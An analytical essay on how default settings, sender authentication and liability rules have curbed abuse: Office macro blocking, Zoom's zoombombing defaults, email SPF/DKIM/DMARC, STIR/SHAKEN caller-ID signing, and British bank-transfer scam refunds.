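The most quoted evidence that the block worked comes from Proofpoint, which sells email security. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022.

These dates make the figure hard to interpret. The period ended a month before Microsoft resumed the rollout, so most of the fall came while most users could still enable macros with one click. Proofpoint attributes the fall to attackers changing their methods in response to the announcements. This is plausible, because criminals who depend on a technique have good reason to test a replacement before they need it. But at least two other things could explain part of the fall. Microsoft had announced in October 2021 that it would disable an older type of Excel macro by default, and that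 block was in place by February 2022, so some of the decline may reflect a default that had already changed. The figures also count campaigns, so a few large groups can change them substantially. The group behind the Emotet malware probably caused a jump in the use of the older macros in March 2022, and its activity dropped off in April.

Attackers also moved to other kinds of file, which is displacement in a fairly pure form. Over the same period:

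| Attachment type | Change in use, October 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Macro-enabled documents | Down about 66% |
| Container and shortcut files together | Up nearly 175% |
| ISO disk images (one kind of container) | Up over 150% |
| Windows shortcuts (LNK files) | Up 1,675% |

A container is a file that holds other files, such as a ZIP archive or an ISO, which is a copy of a whole disc. Containers were useful to attackers because Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but often not on the document inside, so Office treated the document as a local file and offered the old button to enable macros. An attacker could also avoid macros by putting a shortcut in the container that started a malicious program when clicked.

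These percentages don't show whether attacks fell overall, because that depends on the starting numbers. If there were 100 macro campaigns in October 2021, a 66 per cent fall would remove 66 of them. A 175 per cent rise in container and shortcut campaigns would outweigh that fall only if there were more than about 38 of those in the same month. Even this calculation is too simple, because a campaign that hides a macro document in a container might be counted in both groups. The 1,675 per cent figure is so large mainly because attackers had rarely used shortcuts before.

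*Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* (Wixey, 2022) uses a second, slightly later dataset of detections by Sophos products from April to September 2022. Detections of common Office formats fell, while those of disk images rose, peaking in July. The pattern for archives was much less clear. Detections of obscure formats rose until mid-June and then fluctuated, while those of ordinary formats such as ZIP changed little until a spike in September. Wixey thought it was too early to say whether the shift would last.

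He also saw a benefit in this displacement. In one attack from August 2022, the victim had to follow a link in an email, download a disk image and open a shortcut, which ran a script that loaded the malware. Each extra step gives security software another chance to detect the attack and the victim another chance to become suspicious. Displacement may therefore have made people somewhat safer even if the number of attempts stayed the same, though neither Proofpoint nor Wixey measured how many attempts succeeded.

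Attackers and Microsoft continued to respond to each other after the period these figures cover. In November 2022 Microsoft changed Windows so that files inside a disk image would also carry the mark. Early in 2023 attackers began using OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, because its pages could contain hidden files. Microsoft began blocking dangerous file types in OneNote that spring. These later changes took months, compared with 27 years for the macro block.

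### Zoom

Zoom built its meeting service for large organisations with their own IT departments. Then the pandemic closed offices and schools, and daily use rose from about 10 million people in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020, according to the chief executive's message reported in WAMC's *Video meeting platform Zoom addresses criticisms as it sees explosive growth* (2020). Strangers began "zoombombing" meetings, joining them to shout abuse or show obscene pictures.

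In *Navigating a New Chapter for Zoom*, Yuan (2020) acknowledged the cause. Zoom already had passwords and waiting rooms, where the host admits each person individually, but they "were not default or mandatory." The company had assumed that new customers would set up these protections themselves, as businesses did, but many were schools improvising their first online lessons with no IT staff.

On 20 March 2020 the *New York Times* published a story about zoombombing, and Zoom posted advice the same day on keeping intruders out, according to the references in a notice from Western Carolina University. On 31 March Zoom turned on waiting rooms by default for schools, two days earlier than planned, according to its message in *Zoom Passwords & Waiting Rooms Turned On*. On 3 April it emailed other customers to say that passwords and waiting rooms would be on by default from 5 April for free accounts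 and for paid accounts with a single user. Crépin-Leblond (2020) forwarded a copy to a mailing list in *Zoom Meetings Security Enhancements*.

The first default took 11 days from the *Times* story and the wider one took 16. Counted from early March, when American universities began moving classes online, the delay was about five weeks. Part of the defence may have been in place earlier. According to a news report copied in TechYes' *Zoom security privacy zoombombing passwords waiting rooms default*, new meetings already had passwords, and the April change extended them to meetings scheduled earlier. Passwords became compulsory for free accounts on 9 May, seven weeks after the story.

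It is much less certain how well the new defaults worked. In *A First Look at Zoombombing*, Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020) searched Twitter and the message board 4chan for posts from January to July 2020 that invited others to disrupt a meeting. They found 95 tweets and 123 threads. The invitations were very rare before the lockdowns and declined in June, but most targeted lessons, and the researchers suggest that the school holidays may explain the decline.

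Ling and colleagues also found that insiders, usually students in the class, posted 70 per cent of the invitations on 4chan and 82 per cent of those on Twitter. A password does little when a student posts it along with the link. Some students also posted classmates' names to help intruders get past a teacher checking the waiting room. Ling and colleagues conclude that only a separate link for each participant would be effective.

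The insider figures are probably too high as an estimate for all intrusions. The study looked only at public invitations, so it would miss someone who guessed a meeting number and joined alone, which is the kind of intruder a password stops best. The researchers also counted any invitation that included a password as coming from an insider. After April, that would have included invitations from outsiders who copied a complete link from a public notice. This matters more for Twitter, where 64 of the 95 invitations included a password, than for 4chan, where 20 of the 123 did. Passwords may have stopped many casual intruders, but no one seems to have counted intrusions before and after the change.

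### Time to decide and time to work

The three cases look more alike when the lag is split into parts. In the table, the time to decide runs from the first documented abuse to the announcement of the new default. For Zoom, it starts with the *Times* story.

| Case | Time to decide | Announcement to default | Default to measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRun | About 8 years | 22 months | About 3 months |
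| Office macros | About 27 years | 5 to 11 months | Unclear, since attackers moved early |
| Zoom | 2 weeks | 2 days | Not measured |

Most of the delay at Microsoft came before it announced anything. Once the AutoRun update reached people's computers, infections fell within a few months.

Microsoft's changes were slower partly because they disabled features that people used, whereas Zoom could include the password in the meeting link, so an invited guest still joined with one click. One reader of Cohen's post warned that most mobile internet modems would no longer install themselves when plugged in, and that some came with no instructions for installing them by hand. A reader quoted on the Sophos website complained that he could no longer easily send a macro to help a colleague who was less good with computers. The old settings harmed different people. Someone whose computer caught a worm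 from a USB stick had little reason to suspect AutoRun, but victims of zoombombing knew which product they had been using.

Business customers also had more influence than home users. Microsoft's partners got 22 months to adapt to the AutoRun change, and the macro block was withdrawn after some clients complained, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022). Zoom planned to require a passcode or a waiting room for every meeting from 27 September 2020, according to Chapman University's *New Requirements for Zoom Meetings Update* (2020). A week before the deadline, it dropped the requirement for institutional accounts because of customer feedback, according to CU Denver's *Important Update from Zoom* (2020). Zoom had changed the default for free users in two weeks, but in six months it could not get its institutional customers to accept a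 compulsory rule.

Control over updates mattered too, but mainly for the middle column. Zoom keeps account settings on its own servers, so it could change them overnight. Microsoft had to get new software onto hundreds of millions of computers. Some owners had turned updates off, and large companies choose Office versions that receive changes late. Still, neither firm needed a competitor's consent, unlike an email provider that wants to make sender authentication compulsory.

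## Proving who sent it: email and caller ID

Sender authentication is a technical check that a message or call comes from the address or number it shows. It requires one organisation to attach the proof and another to check it. Zoom could protect its meetings by changing its own servers, but a bank that starts signing its email gains little until its customers' email providers check the signatures. Those providers can do little with the check while most senders don't sign.

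Suppose that 20 per cent of legitimate mail carries proof of origin. An inbox provider that refused everything else would lose 80 per cent of its customers' legitimate mail, so it has to deliver unproven mail too. A criminal can then forge a bank's address and leave out the proof, and the bank's customers receive the same forgeries as before, although the bank has paid for signing. Even at 95 per cent, refusing unproven mail would block one legitimate message in twenty, which could be a job offer or a hospital appointment. Early adopters therefore pay for signing for years before they get most of the benefit.

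### An address anyone could type

Jonathan Postel specified SMTP, the protocol that carries email between computers, in RFC 821 in August 1982. It had no step for checking the sender. The sending computer gives a return address, then the recipient's address, then the message, which has its own "From" line that people see. A sender could put any address in either place, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. In 1982 the network joined a few hundred computers at universities, companies and military sites, and their administrators could usually find out who had misbehaved.

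Unwanted email is older than this protocol. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the Digital Equipment Corporation, emailed an advertisement for new computers to several hundred users of the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. He used his own name, so checking the sender's identity would not have stopped him.

Criminals began posing as trusted senders on a large scale in the mid-1990s, on America Online (AOL). Attackers could use AOHell, a program that circulated from about 1995, to message one AOL member after another while posing as staff who needed to confirm a password or card number. People soon called this phishing. AOL ran the whole service and knew which account had sent each message, and victims saw the real account name. The attackers lied only about who was behind the account. AOL responded with a standing notice that its staff would never ask for a password or billing details.

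### Filters, which each provider can run alone

A spam filter needs no cooperation from senders, so any provider could install one and protect its own users the same day. Many early filters used lists of forbidden words or of computers known to send spam. Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (August 2002) popularised a statistical method that learns from mail people have already sorted. The filter starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each word:

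$$\text{odds of spam} = \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. If "refinance" appears in 4 per cent of spam and 0.1 per cent of legitimate mail, a message with that word has odds of 40 to 1. If the message also contains the name of the recipient's street, which is 50 times more common in legitimate mail, the odds drop to 0.8 to 1. The formula wrongly assumes that words occur independently, but the method still works well. Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 in every 1,000 spam messages he received.

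Filters now stop most unwanted mail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. If these figures are right, up to 15 million a day still get through. The figures are Google's own, and the company can't count bad messages that neither its filter nor its users recognised. A good forgery of a bank's email is the hardest to recognise, because it can copy the bank's wording exactly.

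### Three checks on the sender

Email engineers built sender authentication in three stages. Each check concerns the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

| Check | What it checks | First published |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Whether the computer delivering the mail is on a list published by the owner of the return address's domain | 2003 |
| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | Whether a digital signature on the message matches a key that the signing domain has published | 2007 |
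| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) | Whether the domain in the visible From line matches one that SPF or DKIM has verified | 2012 |

SPF and DKIM left a large gap. A criminal could use his own domain for the return address and the signature, pass both checks, and still put a bank's address in the From line, which is the one people see. DMARC closed this gap by requiring the domain in the From line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM.

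DMARC also eased the problem of adopting early. A domain's owner can publish a "reject" policy to ask providers to refuse mail that shows the domain's address but fails the check. Providers can follow that request without refusing unauthenticated mail from other domains. So a bank that publishes this policy gets protection at every provider that honours it, even if no other bank uses DMARC.

But a strict policy can block legitimate mail. If a university forwards a bank's email to a graduate, the message arrives from the university's computer, which is not on the bank's SPF list. If a mailing list adds a footer, the DKIM signature no longer matches the text. When Yahoo published a reject policy for its own addresses in April 2014, other providers began refusing posts that Yahoo users sent through mailing lists. Many domain owners chose a policy of "none" instead, which asks providers to report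 failures but take no action.

Google's security blog reported in December 2013 that 91.4 per cent of the legitimate mail reaching Gmail passed SPF or DKIM. But Gmail kept accepting unauthenticated mail for almost nine more years.

### Gmail makes it compulsory

In 2022 Gmail began requiring some form of authentication on all mail sent to it. The number of unauthenticated messages that its users received then fell by 75 per cent, according to Kumaran. Because Gmail was refusing such mail, the drop mostly reflects enforcement of the rule. It does not measure how many criminals gave up and how many learned to authenticate.

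From February 2024, Gmail set stricter rules for bulk senders, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. They had to use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy and make the From line match a verified domain. They also had to offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3 per cent. Yahoo announced similar rules at the same time.

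Senders hurried to comply. Valimail, which sells authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains that newly set up authentication or a DMARC policy in the first sixty days of 2024. Its article, *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, also cites figures Google gave to *Forbes* showing a further 65 per cent fall in unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024.

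The 265 billion messages are equal to only about 5 per cent of the unwanted messages Gmail blocks in a year, which total about 5.5 trillion at 15 billion a day. Some of the 265 billion were surely legitimate newsletters whose owners fixed their settings. The two falls also can't be combined into a single drop of 91 per cent, because the first counts messages that users received and the second counts messages sent to them.

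Gmail could impose these rules because of its size. Valimail estimates that it has 2.5 billion users, so a shop that can't reach Gmail addresses can't email a large share of its customers. Before 2022, senders who ignored authentication usually faced no consequences, but now their own mail doesn't get delivered.

Until late 2025, many senders who broke the rules got warnings or delays. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announces stricter enforcement from November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. The rules don't apply to mail sent to Google Workspace accounts, which businesses use, and a fraudulent invoice is most likely to go to a business. Senders can also comply with a DMARC policy of "none", which according to Valimail most email marketers who rushed to meet the deadline chose. Under that policy, providers have no instruction to refuse mail that forges the sender's domain.

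### Why authenticated mail can still be fraudulent

Suppose a customer of North Bank receives a message from security@northbank-alerts.example saying her account is locked. A criminal registered that domain yesterday and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly. The message passes all three checks because it did come from that domain, but the checks don't show that North Bank uses a different one. On a phone she may see only the name "North Bank", which the criminal typed in.

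A stolen mailbox is worse for the victim. A criminal with a builder's password can wait until the builder is about to bill a client, then reply to their email conversation from the builder's real address with an invoice that has a new account number. Domain checks won't detect this. The client's best protection is to call the builder before paying, and companies try to teach such habits through phishing training.

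Authentication still helps indirectly in these cases. A criminal who can't spoof the bank's domain needs his own, and a filter can treat a day-old domain as a higher risk. Kumaran says the 2022 rule let Gmail block malicious mail "with higher precision", which fits this explanation, though he gives no figure.

### A law against false caller ID

American telephone companies began selling caller ID in the late 1980s. The caller's side supplies the number that appears on the screen. A business with its own switchboard could choose which number to show, usually for an innocent reason, such as displaying its main line when a salesman called from his desk. Internet telephony later let almost anyone do the same. In 2004 a website called Star38 began selling false caller ID, with debt collectors as its intended customers, and others soon followed.

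President Obama signed the Truth in Caller ID Act on 22 December 2010. It prohibits false caller ID only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that some false numbers protect people. For example, a doctor may ring from her own phone and show the surgery's number, and a domestic violence shelter may hide its number.

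The law was difficult to enforce, and callers abroad, who make many of the fraudulent calls, had little to fear from it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones, can impose fines but has to ask the Department of Justice to collect them. Between January 2018 and November 2023 it referred nine robocall cases to the department, which actively pursued two. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) says that nobody collected any such penalties in 2024, although the Congressional Research Service credits the department with recovering $9.9 million from one Idaho man that year.

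Congress then directed the FCC to make telephone companies authenticate caller ID, under the TRACED Act, which President Trump signed on 30 December 2019. Large companies had to start by 30 June 2021. Most small companies had until June 2022 or June 2023. The FCC set the earlier deadline for those without their own network equipment because it thought they were likely sources of illegal robocalls.

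### How a phone company signs a call

The system has the awkward name STIR/SHAKEN. STIR is the set of internet protocols for proving a caller's number, and SHAKEN is the American industry's standard way of using them. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the process, which runs as follows for an ordinary call:

1. The caller's phone company decides how much it can vouch for and picks a letter, called the attestation level. It gives an A if it knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number, a B if it knows the customer but not whether the number is theirs, and a C if it can vouch for neither, as with many calls from abroad.
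2. The company puts the number, the letter and its own identity into a short digital token, signs it with a secret key and sends it along with the request to set up the call.
3. The networks in between pass the token on.
4. The recipient's phone company uses a published key to check that nobody has changed the token. It then combines the letter with other clues to decide whether to put the call through, label it as likely spam or block it.

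A phone company needs authorisation from an industry scheme to get a key that others will accept. The body in charge, STI-GA (2026), reports more than 1,900 authorised companies. More than 550 of them joined in 2025 after the FCC stopped letting companies sign with somebody else's certificate. The yearly fee runs from $450 to $97,500 depending on size.

The signature identifies the phone company but not the customer's reason for calling. It still helps investigators trace illegal calls. Without a signature, they ask the last company in the chain which company sent it the call, then ask that company the same question, and so on back to the first. A signature gives them the first company's name immediately.

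### Signatures lost on the way

The token travels in the set-up message of an internet-style call, but older parts of the telephone network have no place for it. Many of them use Signaling System 7, the command channel that put an end to blue boxes in America. Its designers did not build it to prove a caller's number to an unfamiliar network. If a signed call crosses even one of these older parts, it arrives without its token. The TRACED Act exempts these older networks from signing.

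A simple model shows how quickly the losses mount:

$$V = s\,r^{n}$$

Here $V$ is the share of calls that arrive signed, $s$ is the share signed at the start, $r$ is the chance that a signature survives one handover between networks, and $n$ is the number of handovers. Suppose companies sign 95 per cent of calls, each handover preserves 80 per cent of signatures, and a typical call has three handovers. Then 49 per cent of calls arrive signed. If every remaining company started signing, the share would rise only to 51 per cent. If the networks in the middle preserved 90 per cent of signatures at each handover, it would rise to 69 per cent. A small phone company can therefore comply fully with the law and see little improvement, because the result depends mainly on equipment it doesn't own.

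The best public series comes from TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software and measures the calls that its customers receive:

| Month | Calls arriving signed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 24% |
| October 2025 | 38.8% |
| January 2026 | 44.9% |
| July 2026 | 54.3% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% |

The first two figures appear in a filing by INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2025), which represent newer and smaller phone companies. The rest come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) and its successors for July (TransNexus, 2026) and August (TransNexus, 2026). August's figure is the highest yet. Only 33.8 per cent of calls that month arrived with an A. (The Congressional Research Service puts "fully signed" traffic at about 45 per cent in early 2026, but that matches TransNexus' January figure for signatures of any level. The share with an A was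 29.7 per cent.)

The rise has not been steady. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026) puts the share at 48.8 per cent, the highest in 20 months, so it must have dropped sharply in between. The share would reach 95 per cent around the end of 2028 at the average pace of January to August 2026, but not until 2034 at the pace of 2022 to 2025. Neither projection is very reliable, because the share has fallen before and jumped by 5.5 percentage points in July alone. The sample also covers only one vendor's customers, who may not be typical of the country.

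The average combines very different rates for large and small carriers. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) reports data from Transaction Network Services (TNS), another vendor. In 2025, 85 per cent of the traffic between the largest carriers was signed, compared with 17.5 per cent between smaller ones. The largest carriers had already reached 85 per cent in 2023, according to GSMA's *TNS 2024 Robocall Investigation Report* (2024). By the middle of 2026 they were still at about 85 per cent, and smaller carriers were at around 20 per cent, according to TNS (2026). A $450 fee can't explain the difference. Small carriers have to replace old switches, often with few technical staff, and the people who benefit most are other companies' customers.

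TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls through older networks to remove the signatures that identify them, which it calls laundering. Its evidence is indirect. In 2025, the number of companies authorised to sign calls was growing while the share of calls that arrived signed was falling. Ordinary routing to save money could produce the same pattern. The possibility is still serious, because an exemption meant for companies with old equipment would also protect companies whose business is carrying fraudulent calls.

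### What an A is worth

An A does carry some information. In TransNexus' August data, robocalls (automatically dialled calls with a recorded or artificial voice) made up 1.6 per cent of calls with an A, 3.8 per cent of those with a B and 7.8 per cent of those with a C. Phone companies should consider the grade when deciding whether to label a call as spam.

An A rating is a much weaker guarantee for a person looking at a "verified" tick on a phone. TNS found that 17 per cent of confirmed spoofed calls carried an A. The ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 98.6 per cent of their calls in July 2026 and to 71 per cent in August. The rating is the phone company's own opinion of a customer who pays it. Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic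 integrity."

A phone company that wrongly gives a call an A-level attestation may have checked too little rather than lied. In January 2024, Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to thousands of calls that played a cloned voice of President Biden to New Hampshire voters. The calls showed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with them. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' information more thoroughly.

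Even a correct A-level attestation doesn't show that the caller is honest. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) points out that callers can rent phone numbers for a short time. The caller then has a right to the number, and the phone company can properly give the call an A, but the number doesn't help the recipient identify the caller. Fraudsters also use SIM boxes, devices full of mobile SIM cards that send calls from inside a carrier's own network, so the carrier treats them as ordinary customers. Both methods let fraudsters pass caller ID checks, much as registering a new domain lets them pass email checks.

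### Fewer false numbers, about as many robocalls

The number of robocalls in the United States has barely changed since 2021. YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, has counted roughly 50 to 55 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service cites 4.2 billion for April 2026, a rate of about 50 billion a year. Single months vary a good deal. Telecompetitor's *FCC Takes Aim at Third Parties in the STIR/SHAKEN Caller ID Framework* gives almost 4.9 billion for October 2024, 6.5 per cent more than a year earlier.

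This total is a poor test of caller-ID signing, because it includes school closure notices and appointment reminders, as well as illegal calls from numbers the caller has a right to use. Complaints to the FCC are closer to the point, and they show a more interesting pattern:

| Complaints about | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False caller ID | 57,075 | 31,594 | 29,180 | Down 49% |
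| Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | 97,677 | 57,917 | 73,028 | Down 25% |

Complaints about false numbers fell about twice as fast as complaints about unwanted sales calls, and they kept falling in 2024 while sales-call complaints rose. Signing may have made false numbers less useful, leading callers to switch to rented ones. Complaints are a rough measure, though, because people can report a false number only if they realise it is false, and some may have stopped reporting.

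The evidence of displacement to text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover, is stronger. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Impostor scams led to over $3.5 billion in reported losses in 2025, and impostors most often made contact by text. Texting was also growing for other reasons, so call signing can't explain the whole rise.

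### Does it work? The FCC's reviews

The TRACED Act requires the FCC to assess the efficacy of STIR/SHAKEN every three years. The agency's first report, in 2022, found the system effective at authenticating caller ID. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance point out that the FCC chose to assess only whether the technology authenticates calls when companies use it properly, not whether it reduces illegal calls.

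While preparing its second report in 2025, the FCC asked whether to widen the test to include the effect on spoofed or illegal calls, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). It doesn't seem to have done so. The Congressional Research Service said in May 2026 that the FCC still assesses the technology separately from how widely companies have adopted it, and considers it effective when companies implement it as designed. Citing the 2025 report, the FCC also says the technology helps trace illegal calls and gives better information to the software that blocks and labels them.

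TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises the views of the thirteen groups that commented for the 2025 review. Eight blamed older networks, and five complained of undeserved A ratings. INCOMPAS and the Alliance argued that the system "does not appear efficacious" when measured by whether signatures reach the other end, and they asked for a firm deadline to replace old connections. Their members expect to save money from the change, but the TransNexus figures support their main point. The Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet telephone companies, suggested a deadline no earlier than the end of 2028. NTCA, which represents rural carriers, agreed that the gap was a problem but asked for "clear and reasonable" rules on how networks should connect.

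The largest carriers, whose signatures mostly arrive, were more concerned about false ones. T-Mobile reported spoofed calls with an A rating, and the trade group USTelecom called undeserved A ratings a growing problem. Banks and consumer advocates filed a joint comment asking the FCC to ban companies from using old networks to remove signatures.

### The 2026 proposals

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to define the A, B and C attestation levels in its own rules, close several exemptions and prohibit phone companies from accepting unsigned calls over IP connections. It also proposed that each company check the companies that send it calls, collect evidence of their address, owners, finances and past legal trouble, and monitor them afterwards.

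There is good evidence for that last idea. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90 per cent. The FCC's database listed 10,872 voice providers in April 2026. If ZipDX's sample is at all representative, cutting off a few dozen companies would stop more illegal calls than persuading thousands of small ones to sign their calls. Companies that do business with these offenders often know who they are. Consumer advocates said other companies kept carrying scam calls from one provider, SK Teleco, after repeated notices that investigators had traced such calls to it.

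The FCC has been removing more companies from the database, which obliges other companies to refuse their traffic. It removed nearly 1,400 in August 2025 and 14 more in September 2026 (FCC, 2026). Removal has had little effect on who can sign calls. An FCC order of December 2024 covered more than 2,000 companies, but STI-GA found only 52 that it might need to exclude, partly because most of the others had never joined the signing scheme. By the end of 2025, only seven companies faced losing their right to sign because of a deleted registration, while 99 lost it that year for not paying their fees.

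Critics disagree about what the FCC should do first. In late 2025 it proposed that phones show a verified caller name with any A-level call. NCLC objected that the FCC was building on a signal it had not yet made reliable, and wanted it to deal with rented numbers and false As before that. Another proposal, from April 2026, would require phone companies to collect a government identity number from new and renewing customers. Bode (2026) reports in *shaken/stir* that sixteen groups opposed it on privacy grounds. Their objection has some force, because a rule aimed at a few dozen bad carriers would put ordinary customers' identity details into many more databases.

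The FCC's May proposals would take effect at least 12 months after publication of a final order, and companies would then have another six months to investigate their existing partners. If the FCC adopted the order at the beginning of 2027, those partners could go unexamined until the middle of 2028.

### A large customer base and a legal deadline

The dates for email and the telephone network are in a different order. The email column starts with the AOL phishing, although those attackers didn't need to forge an address. Several states, including Washington in 1998, banned false sender information in commercial email before the first federal law on forged email, the CAN-SPAM Act, did so in December 2003.

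| Step | Email | Lag in years | Caller ID | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First documented abuse | About 1995 | 0 | 2004 | 0 |
| Federal law against false senders | 2003 | 8 | 2010 | 6 |
| Check on the address or number people see | 2012 (DMARC) | 17 | 2018 (SHAKEN) | 14 |
| Check compulsory for large senders or carriers | 2024 (Gmail and Yahoo) | 29 | 2021 | 17 |
| More than half of traffic authenticated on arrival | 2013 or earlier (SPF or DKIM) | 18 or less | 2026 (TransNexus sample) | 22 |

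Email providers made authentication compulsory only after most legitimate senders had adopted it. By then they could refuse unauthenticated mail without losing much legitimate mail, so the rule was widely followed within months. Congress made call signing compulsory when hardly anyone was doing it, 12 years sooner after the first abuse than email providers had acted. But a phone company couldn't refuse unsigned calls without cutting its customers off from much of the country. In August 2026, 45 per cent of the calls in TransNexus' sample still arrived unsigned, so a company that blocked them all would lose far more legitimate calls than fraudulent ones. The FCC's proposed ban on unsigned calls is the closest equivalent to Gmail's rule, but it would not cover calls that arrive over older networks, where most of the signatures are lost.

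## Moving the cost of fraud: bank-transfer scams in Britain

Sender authentication doesn't help a victim who believes a false story and sends the money herself. Britain's main response to this kind of fraud was to change who bears the loss. At first the victim nearly always bore it, but since 7 October 2024 the sending and receiving banks have usually had to refund her and split the cost. Losses have fallen, but the evidence that refunds caused the fall is weaker than the regulator has suggested.

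In a push payment, the payer tells her bank to send the money. In a pull payment, such as a card purchase or a direct debit, the payee collects it. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks the victim into making a push payment. Which?'s *Consumer safeguards in the market for push payments* (2016), a formal complaint by a large consumer organisation, gives an example from 2015. A couple received a genuine emailed invoice for £27,829 from the company building their extension. Three days later a second email, with the same style and logo, said that the company had changed banks. The sender's address differed from the company's by one letter, so a criminal who had registered that domain could have passed every email check. The couple paid £25,000, the most their account allowed in a day. Their bank refused a refund because they had authorised the transfer, and the fraudster's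 bank had none of the money left to return.

That couple paid someone they didn't mean to pay, but more often victims pay the person they intend to, who turns out to be a fraudster. One man, for example, sent £4,500 for a motorhome that never arrived. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Which? authorised push payments super-complaint* (2016) estimated that 85 to 95 per cent of APP scams were of this kind, though the average loss was smaller (£3,000, against £5,600 for misdirected payments).

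Faster Payments, the British system for near-instant transfers, opened in May 2008. Transfers had previously taken about three days, which gave victims time to reconsider. In a review of telephone scams, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and banks, found that only 20 per cent of victims had alerted their bank within two hours, but over 75 per cent had done so within a day. Under the old system, many of those victims would have alerted their bank in time to stop the transfer.

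### Why the bank did not have to pay

The Payment Services Regulations 2009 required a bank to refund a payment that its customer had not authorised, unless the customer had acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But a payment counted as authorised if the customer had consented to it, even if a criminal had tricked them into consenting. A bank's main duty was to carry out its customers' instructions, so it could warn a customer about a payment but generally had to make it if the customer insisted.

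Two of the ombudsman's cases show the effect of this distinction. In both, a fraudster telephoned a woman, pretended to be from her bank, and got her to ring the bank back. He stayed on the line, so she was still talking to him when she thought she had reached the bank. Mrs E gave him enough information to log in to her account, and he took £5,600. The ombudsman decided she should get all of it back. Ms L, who had rung the number on the back of her card, got no refund because she had logged in and made the transfer herself.

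Banks also ignored the recipient's name that a payer typed. The regulations required them only to send the money to the sort code and account number the payer gave. In 2014 the Court of Appeal ruled against Tidal Energy, a company that had entered its supplier's name with a fraudster's account details. The court held that by using the payment system, the company had accepted the banks' standard practice of checking only the numbers.

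### The argument that liability speeds defence

Which? submitted its complaint on 23 September 2016 as a "super-complaint", which the regulator must answer within 90 days. Which? argued that banks build defences where they bear the losses. Banks had developed software to spot unusual card payments, vetted the companies that collect direct debits and added security checks to online accounts. For authorised transfers, they mostly told customers to be careful. In the ombudsman's review, 34 per cent of victims' banks had taken more than 12 hours to contact the bank that received the money.

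Banks told the regulator that better login security had led criminals to persuade customers to make the transfers themselves, which partly supports this argument. So after banks built a defence against the fraud they had to reimburse, some of the criminals moved to fraud that left customers with the losses.

The bank receiving the money had the weakest incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose a bank could prevent £3 million of losses a year by spending £1 million on finding criminals' accounts. Most of the victims are other banks' customers, so if victims bear the loss, the bank saves almost nothing. If it has to pay half of every refund, it saves £1.5 million and the spending makes sense. But if the work cost £2 million, the bank would still lose by doing it, because it bears only half the losses, although society would gain. The same reasoning applies to losses caused by AI agents.

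Which? proposed two rules. Banks could refund every victim who had not been fraudulent or grossly negligent, or refund victims only if the bank had failed to meet set standards. Which? preferred the first, because under it a bank that already met every standard would still save money by inventing a better defence.

The Payment Systems Regulator replied in December 2016 that a wholesale shift of liability was "inappropriate". It feared that customers would become less vigilant or make false claims, and that fraudsters would grow bolder. It was also concerned that banks might raise charges, slow down ordinary payments or stop serving riskier customers. It thought online marketplaces, telephone companies and the police also had a role in tackling the scams.

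Poor data was another reason. The regulator's estimates of the number of scams ranged from about 43,000 a year to 855,000, and only a few of the six largest providers could supply usable figures. The regulator asked the industry to start collecting proper statistics and to agree on how banks should respond to reports of scams. The lack of data was a fair reason for caution, but it was partly a result of the rule in dispute, since banks had little reason to count losses they didn't pay for.

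### A voluntary code and a name check

In May 2019 several large banks began following a voluntary code, the Contingent Reimbursement Model, under which they refunded victims who had taken reasonable care. By 2022 it covered about 90 per cent of relevant transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. In 2023 members refunded 68 per cent of the money their customers lost to APP scams, compared with 17 per cent at other firms. (The second figure leaves out TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee.)

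A victim's chances of a refund still depended heavily on her bank. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) covers the last months before refunds became compulsory. Among the 14 largest banking groups, Nationwide refunded 85 per cent of losses and Danske Bank 24 per cent.

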